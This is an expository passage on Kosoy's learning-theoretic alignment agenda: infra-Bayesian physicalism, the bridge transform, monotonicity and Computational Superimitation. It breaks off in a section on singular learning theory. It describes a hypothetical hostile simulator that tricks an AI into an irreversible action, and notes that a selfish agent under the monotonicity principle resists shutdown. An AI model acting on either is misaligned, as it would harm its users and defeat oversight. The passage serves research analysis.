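AIXI values only its own observations, but many sensible goals concern things that nobody observes directly, such as the number of people who have malaria. One could turn this into a goal about observations by scoring each possible stream of observations by the number of malaria cases the agent would expect after seeing it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy objects that this expectation averages over many possible universes, so a proof that the agent does well by this score need not show that it does well in the universe it inhabits. Two agents with different sensors would also be scoring different things, so it would make no sense to ask whether their goals match.

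AIXI also has trouble locating itself. A theory of physics describes particles or fields everywhere and gives no observer a special place. To predict what its camera will show, AIXI has to add rules that pick out the camera, turn the camera's state into pixel values, and turn AIXI's commands into motor movements. These bridge rules, as Kosoy and Appel call them, may well take longer to write down than the laws of physics, and AIXI gives longer hypotheses lower prior probability. It takes about as many rules to connect the observations to a random clump of dust in outer space as to a robot's computer, so AIXI initially assigns about the same probability to being the dust as to being the robot.

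Bridge rules also distort what the agent believes about physics. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description in terms of the camera, so AIXI can add the clause "and if every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" to any hypothesis without making it much more complex. In terms of particles, a black camera image is an extremely complicated event, and no physicist would expect a law to depend on it. AIXI would take such laws seriously, even though covering a camera is no reason to doubt physics.

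A hostile agent could exploit the same weakness. Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligent AI called Kappa, and an agent called Mu in a purely hypothetical universe. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in such a way that very short bridge rules connect the simulations to Kappa's observations. Kappa then becomes almost certain that it is inside a simulation. Mu can choose when to make the simulation depart from reality so that Kappa takes an irreversible action in Mu's favour. For this to work, Kappa has to predict Mu's motives in some detail.

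Kosoy and Appel argue that learning a bridge rule can take much longer in practice than its length suggests. The rule is only a few thousand bits long, so one might expect AIXI to learn it after a correspondingly small number of mistakes. But an agent guessing an n-bit password may need around 2ⁿ attempts. A malign hypothesis can also predict everything correctly until the one occasion that matters, so the agent may get little evidence against it beforehand.

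### Beliefs that allow for the worst case

An agent inside the universe can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself, so the truth will lie outside the hypotheses it can consider. Kosoy and Appel had already developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. AXRP (2021) mentions a second reason for it, that an environment may simulate the agent and treat it well or badly depending on what the agent will do.

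A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions, without considering any more likely than another, and chooses the action whose worst expected loss is lowest. Suppose you lose 10 points for being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 4 points for carrying one all day. A Bayesian who thinks the chance of rain is 30% expects to lose 3 points by leaving the umbrella at home, so leaves it. For an infra-Bayesian who knows only that the chance is between 20% and 60%, the worst expected loss from leaving the umbrella is 6 points, so the agent takes it.

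Statisticians call such sets credal sets, and infra-Bayesian beliefs generalize them, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*. The generalization lets the numbers in a distribution add up to less than one, but this doesn't change the basic idea.

### One belief about programs and physics

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs output and about the state of the physical universe. A computational universe is a table that gives an output for every program on a finite list, and Γ is the set of all such tables. Most of them contain mistakes, such as 16 for 7 × 9, but the agent doesn't know in advance which table is correct. The hypothesis also has a set Φ of possible physical states and an infra-Bayesian belief Θ about pairs of a table from Γ and a state from Φ. For example, if the table gives a king's pawn move as a chess program's first output, the physical state might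 contain a board on which that pawn has moved.

Each hypothesis can use its own Φ. One might describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields, and the agent gives each hypothesis an ordinary prior probability. The agent's own source code is on the list of programs, so its actions are the outputs of one more program. The agent needs no bridge rules to connect its observations to physics.

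But if Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next, a goal defined by "the number of paperclips" has no fixed meaning. An obvious remedy is to require every hypothesis to include a map ν from its physical states to some fixed ontology that contains paperclips. This map is similar to de Blanc's φ, which translated the states of a new model into those of an old one.

Kosoy and Appel reject this because ν is itself a bridge rule. Mu could arrange the microscopic details of its own universe so that a very short ν maps them to a picture of Kappa's paperclips. The problem with the towel also returns. Once a hypothesis contains a way of recognising paperclips, it takes little extra complexity to add that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red.

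The argument shows that an agent which prefers short hypotheses may choose a bad map even if a correct one exists. The objection would be much weaker if people could supply the right ν for every possible physics, but that would mean solving ontology identification separately for each theory the agent might consider.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead attaches value to the computations that physical processes carry out. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the underlying view is that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. On this view, a person's happiness counts equally in a brain and in a perfect simulation of that brain. Anyone who thinks the simulation would lack something important will not accept this premise.

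Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, according to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She wanted a name closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. The old name had also become awkward, because the theory treats physical theories as meaningless until combined with beliefs about computable mathematics, and one could see that as a rejection of physicalism.

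### Which programs the universe runs

If value depends on which programs are running, the agent needs a way to infer this from a hypothesis about physics. The bridge transform provides one. Its basic idea is that the universe runs a program when something physical depends on the program's output.

The transform adds a set α of tables to each pair of a table and a physical state. The physical universe doesn't distinguish between the tables in α, which always include the true one. If every table in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe is running that computation, perhaps because someone typed it into a calculator or because 63 objects lie in a 7 by 9 grid. If one table in α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so the universe isn't running the computation.

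A swapping rule determines which sets α the transform allows. If we apply any mapping from tables to tables throughout a proposed belief and keep only the cases in which the new table is in α, the result must still fit the original hypothesis. So an agent may treat two tables as physically indistinguishable only if its hypothesis allows the same physical events with either.

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is green or red. The agent has no idea what the program outputs. If the output is 0, the lamp is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If the output is 1, these probabilities are reversed.

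Suppose the output is 0. The probability that the program isn't running is then at most 0.2, which is the sum of the bounds for a red lamp and a green lamp. The cases in which the program isn't running and the lamp is red have a probability of at most 0.1, because red is that unlikely when the output is 0. The cases in which the program isn't running and the lamp is green must still fit the hypothesis if we change the output to 1. The hypothesis gives green a probability of only 0.1 when the output is 1, so these cases also have a probability of at most 0.1.

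The general formula uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is ½(|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8. The greatest possible probability that the program isn't running is one minus this distance, or 0.2. The lamp's behaviour is the same as if it copied the program 80% of the time and a fair coin the other 20%. The distance would be 0 if the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, in which case the program might not be running, and 1 if each output always gave a different colour, in which case it would certainly be running.

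The transform gives only an upper limit. It never rules out that the program is running, because a closer look at the world could always reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

### What happens when the physics becomes more detailed

Suppose the agent discovers a memory chip in the lamp that stores the program's output exactly. The more detailed physical states now distinguish the two outputs perfectly, so the probability that the program isn't running falls from at most 0.2 to zero. Kosoy and Appel prove that more detail can only narrow the agent's uncertainty in this way. With a more detailed ontology, the agent can learn that more programs are running, but it can't learn that a program it was sure about isn't running.

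Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent's conclusions about programs stay exactly the same when it starts to track a detail that depends on the programs only through things it already tracks. A blurred photograph of the lamp is one such detail, because it depends on the program only through the lamp's colour. An agent can therefore switch from a theory of large objects to a theory of atoms and reach the same conclusions, as long as the atoms contain no further information about the programs.

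The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before it averages them. In one hypothesis, the lamp is green exactly when the output is 0, and in another it is green exactly when the output is 1. Each implies that the program is running. But if the agent averaged the two hypotheses first, the lamp would be green half the time whatever the output, and the program would seem to have no physical effect. After transforming each hypothesis, the agent discards the description of physics and then averages. Every belief is then about the same two things, the table of outputs and the set α, so the goal can refer to them whatever physics the agent started with.

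### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

For an ordinary Bayesian belief, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running. Suppose the agent thinks that a program is equally likely to output 0 or 1, and that nothing physical depends on it. Suppose also that in some cases the output is 1 and the program isn't running. The swapping rule lets us change the output to 0 in those cases, which raises the probability of output 0 above one half. That contradicts the agent's belief, so there can be no such cases. An infra-Bayesian agent with no idea of the output allows every probability from 0 to 1, so the swap doesn't contradict its belief.

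The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own behaviour. To judge an action, it considers only the tables in which its source code outputs that action. If it were already certain of its choice, it would have no tables to consider for the other actions, and the worst case over an empty set can look perfect.

This raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. If an agent's hypothesis includes a program's output as a known fact, the transform treats the program as running, even if nothing in the universe depends on that output except the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel point out that this knowledge is physical too, since the agent is part of the universe. A second agent who knows that the first has learned the output should agree that the universe now contains it. Kosoy and Appel want theorems about when agents must agree, because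 a user and an AI with the same goal could pursue different things if they disagreed about which programs were running.

### Gliders and diamonds

Kosoy and Appel work out a goal of this kind for Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The agent wants as many gliders as possible.

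The game has no location in physics, so the agent works out which pieces of the game's history the universe computes. A piece has to include all the earlier cells that determine its later ones. For example, a piece that includes a single cell at step four must also include a 3 by 3 block at step three, a 5 by 5 block at step two, a 7 by 7 block at step one and a 9 by 9 block at the start. Every table in α must also show the rules of the game turning the earlier cells into the later ones, which means that the universe has run those updates. The agent scores each piece by the worst complete history that contains it, and the agent's loss is the score of the best piece.

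A laptop that simulates a glider satisfies this goal, and so does a person who simulates one by moving pebbles on a board. The goal isn't defined in terms of electrons or pebbles, so the agent doesn't have to revise it if physicists replace electrons with something else in their theories. A second laptop running exactly the same game doesn't satisfy the goal any further, because α records whether the universe runs a program, not how many times.

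Like the Game of Life, a theory of physics has states and rules for how they change, so the same construction should work for diamonds. Programmers could write the atomic physics of 1900 as a program and define diamond within it. The agent would then try to make the universe run histories of that program that contain a lot of diamond. Unlike the agent in Arbital's example, it could still believe in quarks or quantum fields, because the old theory appears only in its goal.

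It is harder to tell whether the real universe runs the program, because real atoms don't behave exactly as the physics of 1900 predicts. Nothing in the definitions guarantees that a jeweller's window computes the old theory closely enough for its diamonds to count. Kosoy and Appel allow the theory in the goal to be incomplete and use an imprecise belief to cover what it leaves open. They don't yet know how to handle a theory that includes chance.

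They also accept that there is no single correct definition. One programmer might define diamond by its hardness and chemistry, and another by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions could agree in our universe but differ in others. Someone still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

For human values, Kosoy and Appel suggest a goal based on a "theory of people" that is implicit in our brains. Since nobody can write that theory down, the AI would have to infer the goal from the user.

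### The monotonicity principle

The 2021 theory has the strange consequence that an agent may have no reason to prevent a program from running, even if the program would add to its loss. The transform always allows for the possibility that more programs are running, and the agent judges its options by the worst case. Suppose the agent has a loss of 10 if a program that simulates someone in agony is running, and a loss of 0 otherwise. It can never rule out that the program is running, so its worst-case loss is 10 whatever it does.

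A preference against running a program therefore has no effect on what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the loss never to increase when more programs run, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent can prefer green to red, but having neither experience, which means not existing, must be the worst outcome, and having both must be at least as good as having either one.

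For a selfish agent, death is then the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters. An extra world cut off from ours can never be bad for this agent, however much suffering it contains, although people seem able to imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

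Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021, ordered roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. People took many centuries to stop believing that their own minds had a special place in the universe, so a theory of human values might have to give those minds a special place.

The second response was that something is wrong with the mathematics. They had a simple fix, which was to keep only the members of the bridge transform in which as little computation as possible is running. But this would invalidate the results about more detailed physics, and they expected it to interfere with learning.

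They also suggested that an agent can never be sure what death is like, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst outcome without breaking the principle. The last response was to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

Kosoy and Appel thought that the practical damage might be small. An AI that learned a user's goal and applied the principle to it would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than that, but if those are the only options, something has already gone badly wrong. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. An AI that serves several users might have a reason, because it could make a separate world for each of them, and Alice's might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. They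 warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

### A transform without monotonicity

In a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy announces a "seemingly satisfactory solution to monotonicity", which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sets out in full. The solution replaces the original transform, now called the liberal bridge transform, with a conservative one. The conservative transform starts from the simple repair of 2021 and keeps only the members of the liberal transform in which as little as possible is running. It then adds whatever the swapping rule requires, along with all averages of the results. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

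In the lamp example, the liberal transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.2 that the program isn't running, whereas the conservative transform fixes it at 0.2. Under the conservative transform, an agent with a loss of 10 if the program runs has an expected loss of 8. If it disconnects the lamp so that its colour no longer depends on the program, the expected loss falls to 0. The agent now has a reason to stop a computation it considers bad.

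This matters for simulations inside the agent's own reasoning. An agent that wants to know how somebody would react to a terrible experience could simulate the person in full detail, but the simulation might suffer as much as the person would. Under the new definitions, the agent can count that suffering as a loss wherever the computation takes place. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that the agent would rely on rules of thumb instead, since it can often predict that an experience would be unpleasant without computing exactly what it would be like.

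The new theory also redefines a hypothesis as a belief about the table of outputs and the set α, with no physical states in it. The main requirement is the swapping rule. Roughly, this means that if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must be running too, and that two logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't. Physical theories are still useful for constructing hypotheses, because the conservative transform turns any belief about programs and physics into a valid hypothesis.

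The lamp also shows that the repair can make the agent's beliefs exclude something it later discovers. If the agent discovers the memory chip, the probability that the program isn't running drops from exactly 0.2 to zero, which the earlier belief had ruled out but would have allowed under the liberal transform. The goal is still well defined when the agent adopts a more detailed ontology, but the agent may have been wrong about how well it was achieving the goal.

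Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still captures a fact about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't become confident that a program isn't running anywhere. This limits the guarantees one can hope to prove for an agent whose goal is to prevent a computation.

### Hidden rewards

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes Kosoy's second answer to the question of how an agent can value things it doesn't observe, which she calls hidden rewards. The designers write down an ontology as a set of states, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The rules can be imprecise, so the designers don't have to describe the world completely. They then assign rewards to the states, whether or not the agent can tell which state it is in.

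The agent's model of the world can be much more detailed than the designers' model. It must include a map from its states to the designers' states, and it must behave as the designers' rules allow. For example, the designers might distinguish only between "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is gone", while the agent tracks the position of every atom and uses the map to work out which description applies.

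This map plays the same role as the ν that Kosoy and Appel rejected in 2021, so the same worries about short but wrong maps seem to apply. Hidden rewards don't remove the agent's special place in its own model either. Kosoy proposes them to solve the problem of what goals can refer to, and she thinks there may be a natural way to translate them into infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Learning is also harder when the reward is hidden. Suppose one of two levers protects the diamond and the other destroys it, but the agent sees the same thing whichever it pulls. It can't learn which lever to use, however many experiments it runs. Theorems about learning usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, but that assumption isn't enough here.

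Kosoy also wants ontologies to be "undogmatic", meaning compatible with anything the agent might observe, since the real world may not fit the designers' concepts. The atomic physics of 1900 would apparently qualify, since Arbital's agent could fit any webcam picture to it, but that agent still counted diamonds in the wrong universe. An undogmatic ontology ensures that the agent always has some translation, which may not be the one its designers would want.

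### What remains unproved

For the original theory, Kosoy and Appel prove that a selfish physicalist agent gets the same expected loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian one if the world has a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment and the agent can't run simulations of itself. Most of their other theorems concern the mathematical properties of the bridge transform. Kosoy and Appel don't prove that a physicalist agent would learn faster than AIXI or avoid Mu's attack. Without bridge rules, the malign hypothesis loses its overwhelming advantage, but the attack is still possible.

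The basic definitions cover only finite sets of programs and physical states, although Kosoy has since proposed a way to handle infinitely many programs. She has also reported a treatment of quantum mechanics, which the 2021 version lacked. Nobody has settled which prior the agent should use, and nobody knows how much computation the bridge transform would take for a realistic hypothesis.

The largest gap is that no theorem yet shows that a practical algorithm can satisfy Kosoy's proposed definition of learning for a physicalist agent. An agent can't learn everything about the physical universe by experiment, because some mistakes are irreversible, so her definition concerns facts about computations, which the agent can discover by running programs. The definition ignores the side effects of running them, including any suffering in the simulations.

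*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a more general argument for the theory. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory mainly to remove the agent's special place in its own beliefs, but it also offers answers to questions about unobserved rewards, simulated suffering and what it means for two agents to share a goal. An arbitrary fix for the original problem would be unlikely to do all this, so the theory may capture something fundamental about agents. This is some evidence for the theory, but several of the answers follow directly from the decision to define goals over computations, and that decision could still be wrong.

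## Superimitation: inferring a person's goals instead of translating concepts

Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows an agent to have goals about which programs the universe runs, but nobody can write down human values in that form. Kosoy proposes that the AI infer them from the user. In superimitation, an AI receives another agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. It infers that agent's goals and pursues them much better than the agent could. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually aim only to match the person's performance, or to improve on it by removing random errors.

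Superimitation is the core of an alignment protocol that Kosoy first called PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it Physicalist Superimitation, and a later note there renames it Computational Superimitation.

The protocol treats a person as a program, which determines her choices even in situations she will never face, and the AI looks for the utility function that best explains the whole program. The AI doesn't have to identify which part of its own model corresponds to "diamond" or "happiness", because if she wants diamonds, her concept of diamond already affects what she would choose in any situation. Programmers don't have to decide in advance whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. That depends on the inferred utility function, and so partly on what she would choose after learning about neutrons.

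### The protocol in order

The AI starts with many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it finds all the agents that would exist if the hypothesis were true and looks for the user among them. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, scoring the outcome under each hypothesis by the utility function it inferred for that hypothesis.

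These steps define what the AI should optimize, but a practical AI wouldn't literally carry them out. Kosoy hopes an efficient algorithm can approximate the result, much as some learning algorithms approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning without tracking every hypothesis.

### Detecting agents

Watching a person's body would not show what she would do in situations that never arise. It would also leave unclear where she ends and her surroundings begin, since her inputs might be the light on her retinas or the signals that reach her cortex, and her inner monologue might count as an output. Even if researchers settled on her muscles as the output and attached sensors to them, the AI might learn to refer to the sensors instead.

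To find the person, the protocol uses the bridge transform to infer which programs the universe is running, then a measure of agency to pick out the programs that are agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy informally described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants her theory to cover humans as well as machines, partly so that it can describe how an AI learns values from people.

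The formal measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Slightly simplified, the agency of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves the goal U at least as well as π does. The first term is large if no simple policy does as well as π, and the second is small if the goal is easy to describe. So a policy counts as agentic if it pursues some goal well and that goal is much simpler than the policy. The full definition looks for a prior along with the goal, because an agent may act sensibly on beliefs that happen to be false.

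For example, suppose the shortest program that plays chess as well as a certain player is 100,000 bits long, and the rules and aim of chess take 1,000 bits to describe. With winning at chess as the goal, the player scores 99,000. With making exactly the moves she makes as the goal, she scores about zero, because that goal takes about 100,000 bits to describe. A rock can't score highly on any goal, because its behaviour is too simple.

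The example works only if we ignore programs that take impractically long to run. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, and if we counted it, winning at chess would give the player a score near zero. Kosoy's first definition has no time limit. She expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that accounts for computing resources, but finding one is an open problem in her programme.

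An older measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An environment's simplicity depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language used to describe it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this choice makes the measure entirely subjective. Kosoy's measure changes by at most a constant when the language changes. The constant could still be large, so the measure is more informative about highly agentic systems than about slightly agentic ones.

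### Identifying the user

The universe contains many agents besides the user, including other people, animals and perhaps other AI systems. Kosoy assumes for simplicity that the AI should serve one person. She identifies that person by cause and effect between programs, where one program affects a second if the first's output determines whether the second runs or what input it receives.

In one scenario, the AI starts up in a room with the user. The user reads everything the AI prints on a terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other observes, and no other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI during its early history. The designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counts as an agent. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter with him.

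Cause and effect also define the moment when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI imitates only the user as she was before that moment, so it gains nothing by changing her into someone easier to please. It can still learn how she would behave in new situations, because her program determines that too.

PreDCA, the earlier version, looked for "precursors", agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI would discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since a hostile simulator would probably fit that description. This required a way to classify agents, which Kosoy didn't have. The later version relies on the causal loop instead.

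### Inferring the utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner includes all her biases and turns R into actions, so her policy is π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into π.

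Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. She may be a good planner who wants to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and always choose the worst way of doing so. More observations won't help, because both explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Without further assumptions, an AI that tries to serve her can't rule out doing terribly, because whatever it does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

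One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. But any planner and reward function that produce π must contain enough information to describe π, so together they can't be much simpler than π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that are about as simple as possible:

- She wants nothing and acts out π blindly.
- At each moment, she wants to do exactly what π prescribes.
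- At each moment, she wants to do anything except what π prescribes, and she always chooses the action she likes least.

A reasonable explanation is more complex, because it also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives an equally good explanation of about the same complexity but with the opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which no observation can supply.

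Kosoy disagrees, and her reply rests on description complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the planner and reward function that are simplest together. Her measure leaves out the planner and compares the complexity of the goal with that of the simplest policy that does as well as π. If the woman's goal is to do exactly what π prescribes, the goal is as complex as π and the score is about zero. If she wants nothing, the simplest policy does as well as any other, so the score is also about zero. If she wants to get wet, carrying an umbrella is such a bad policy that a trivial one does at least as well, and the score is again about zero.

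This is a good answer to the absurd explanations, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough. The measure assumes that agents are fairly good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. The assumption is harder to defend for a smoker who keeps failing to quit, since "get nicotine" is a simple goal that she pursues quite well. The protocol examines the program she embodies as well as her outward behaviour, which helps. Kosoy suspects that a later version of the measure would treat some of a person's inner mental life as actions and observations, so the smoker's arguments with herself would also be evidence.

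Several sensible goals might still fit the same agent equally well. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions under the same prior, then around every possible history, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The conjecture was false as stated. If the agent never takes a certain action, setting the utility of everything that would follow that action to zero doesn't change the agent's behavior.

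Kosoy suggested several repairs. Utility could depend only on observations or belong to a narrower class of functions. One could also require the agent to choose well even after actions it would never take, or compare the two functions only on histories that the policy can lead to. This last repair may be too weak for superimitation, because the AI has to do things that the user never would.

The version in which utility depends only on observations also has a counterexample. Let k be the number of consecutive green lights the agent sees at the start of its history. The utility functions 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ both reward longer runs of green, and the same policy can be optimal for both, but no rescaling turns one into the other. This policy is very simple, so the conjecture might still hold for highly agentic policies. A set of candidates has replaced the conjecture, and a note in *The Learning-Theoretic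 Agenda* says only that other versions might be true.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would cover only a perfect agent, whose performance nobody could improve. For a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. The AI therefore needs an advantage over the user. It could have extra sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy finds this disappointing because it wouldn't make the AI any better at thinking. She prefers to give it more computing power, so that it can run programs faster than the user can, or ones the user can't run at all.

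### Choosing a policy, with or without bargaining

The simplest version of the protocol averages over hypotheses. Kosoy doubts that this is the best way to combine the goals of different possible users, because it leaves no room for deals between them. Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* records her example of two agents in separate universes. One likes apples but lives where bananas grow better, and the other likes bananas but lives where apples grow better. If both care about fruit in either universe, they can both gain through what philosophers call acausal trade, in which each grows what the other likes even though they can never communicate.

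An optional step would allow such deals by having the AI infer each possible user's prior as well as her utility function, then work out a Nash bargain among all the possible users. A Nash bargain maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Here, the no-deal outcome is the result of the simplest version.

Suppose each universe can produce either four of its own user's favourite fruit or ten of the other user's, and each user thinks the two universes are equally likely to be real. In the simplest version, the AI grows the local user's favourite in each universe, so each user expects two of her favourite fruit. If the AI instead grows the other user's favourite in each universe, each user expects five. Each gains three, and the product of their gains, nine, is the highest that any division of the land can achieve.

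### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

An AI could infer the user's goals correctly and still do something disastrous because of a strange belief. Kosoy therefore counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, since it can start from the same beliefs and see more evidence. But the definition rules out an AI like Kappa, which becomes convinced that it is in a simulation when its user has no reason to think so.

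Kosoy hopes to show that the AI and the user will end up with compatible beliefs. Her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is that two infra-Bayesian physicalists in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. It resembles Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesians with the same prior must agree if their conclusions are common knowledge between them.

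Agents like AIXI can disagree even when they run identical code. As Kosoy explained to Filan, each has a prior about its own observations, so their priors mean different things even if the formulas look the same. Hostile simulators such as Mu have a reason to simulate what the AI's camera shows, but no reason to simulate the user's point of view. A user who reasons like AIXI would therefore give the simulation hypothesis much less weight than the AI does, even though they are in the same room.

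If the AI and its user are physicalists, however, the simulators can't fool the AI without simulating the user as well, because the AI watches him closely. The user judges each hypothesis by whether it contains his own program receiving the observations he has had, and the simulators' universe contains that too. It doesn't matter that the simulators run his program only to deceive the AI, or how many copies of it exist. So the user and the AI should take the simulation about equally seriously. The conjecture implies that the AI won't act on a belief its user would find absurd, but not that the two will reject the simulation.

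The simulators might save effort by running a crude imitation of the user that looks right on camera but isn't detailed enough for the user to recognise as himself. Kosoy doubts that this would work, because the AI would have to be unable to tell the imitation from a real person. If it did work, she would adjust the agent detector to accept crude simulations as users.

Kosoy has also wondered whether the conjecture needs the two agents to have similar goals. If it does, the argument could be circular, because the AI gets its goals by identifying the user correctly, which is one of the things the agreement is supposed to guarantee. The conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove, partly because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

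### Objections to the protocol

Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Our choices are inconsistent, our preferences change, and a mind may be more like a group of agents than a single one. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned is assuming that people have reasonably well-defined values. She compares the imprecision of a person's values to that of the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that the irrationality isn't part of what they want.

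The comparison with the sun is only partly convincing. Every sensible definition of the sun puts its centre in almost the same place, but two sensible accounts of what a smoker wants could lead a powerful AI to do very different things. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need to cover divided minds or changing preferences, but she would start with the simplest model and extend it only once it clearly fails.

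Another objection is that people may not be physicalists. If they value their own experiences from their own point of view, their utility functions aren't about computations in the universe at large. The AI would have to translate the user's goals into computational terms, so a translation problem would return. Kosoy instead proposes an AI that gives the user's point of view a special place in its model of the world, but she has only roughly sketched how this would work.

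The monotonicity principle made this worry more serious in 2023, but Kosoy thinks the new version of the theory removes that difficulty. The argument for shared beliefs still assumes that the user reasons like an infra-Bayesian physicalist, and it is far from clear that anyone does.

The protocol is also informal and far from computable. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and nobody has a practical way to find all the agents in a hypothesis about the universe. Kosoy plans to start with a rigorous toy model under unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions more realistic step by step. She says that at the "semi-realistic" stage, people could perhaps build the system if all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years.

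Mistakes could be hard to correct, because the protocol doesn't make the AI defer to its user. An AI that had confidently inferred the wrong utility function would accept correction only if that function gave it a reason to. Kosoy considers corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, an unnatural concept that is hard to formalize, though she thinks weak versions may be feasible. She relies instead on proving in advance that the inference works, which makes the missing theorem about utility functions more serious.

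### Work since 2023

Recent progress has been on the theory underlying the protocol. In a later review appended to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists new results on quantum mechanics, learning with imprecise beliefs, bargaining between agents and the running time of programs. The most important result for superimitation solves the monotonicity problem, which she calls by far the biggest issue with the framework. She also reports progress on agents that learn by running programs internally, a possible model of human conscious thought, but says a full analysis is still to come.

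None of the results in her review is a theorem about superimitation itself. This fits her plan to give the protocol second priority until the foundations are much more advanced. A paper on sequence prediction that builds on the agenda appeared in April 2026. Computational Superimitation has a new name and a sounder theory of goals to build on, but it still has no toy model in which anyone could prove that the AI infers the right utility function.

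## Developmental interpretability: finding structure through training

Developmental interpretability starts from neural networks that have already been trained, whereas Kosoy's protocol describes an AI that nobody can yet build. Its researchers try to find out which patterns in the data the parts of a network respond to, and a person then names each pattern. They don't assume that the network's concepts match human ones.

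### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model turns parameters into predictions. For example, a language model turns its weights into probabilities for the next word. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a measurable effect on the predictions. A bell curve with an unknown centre and width is regular. A model that fails either condition is singular.

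Neural networks are singular, as a two-weight example shows. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should return the input unchanged. Any pair with ab = 1 does this, so a = 2 and b = ½ works as well as a = b = 1. The best parameters form a curve instead of a single point, and moving along the curve doesn't change the network's output. Large networks have many more ways to change their parameters without changing their output, such as swapping two neurons.

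The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to a network's complexity. Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the learning coefficient, λ, instead. Take all the parameters whose loss is within some small ε of the lowest possible loss, then halve ε. The learning coefficient is the number of bits needed to pick out the smaller set within the larger one, in the limit as ε goes to zero:

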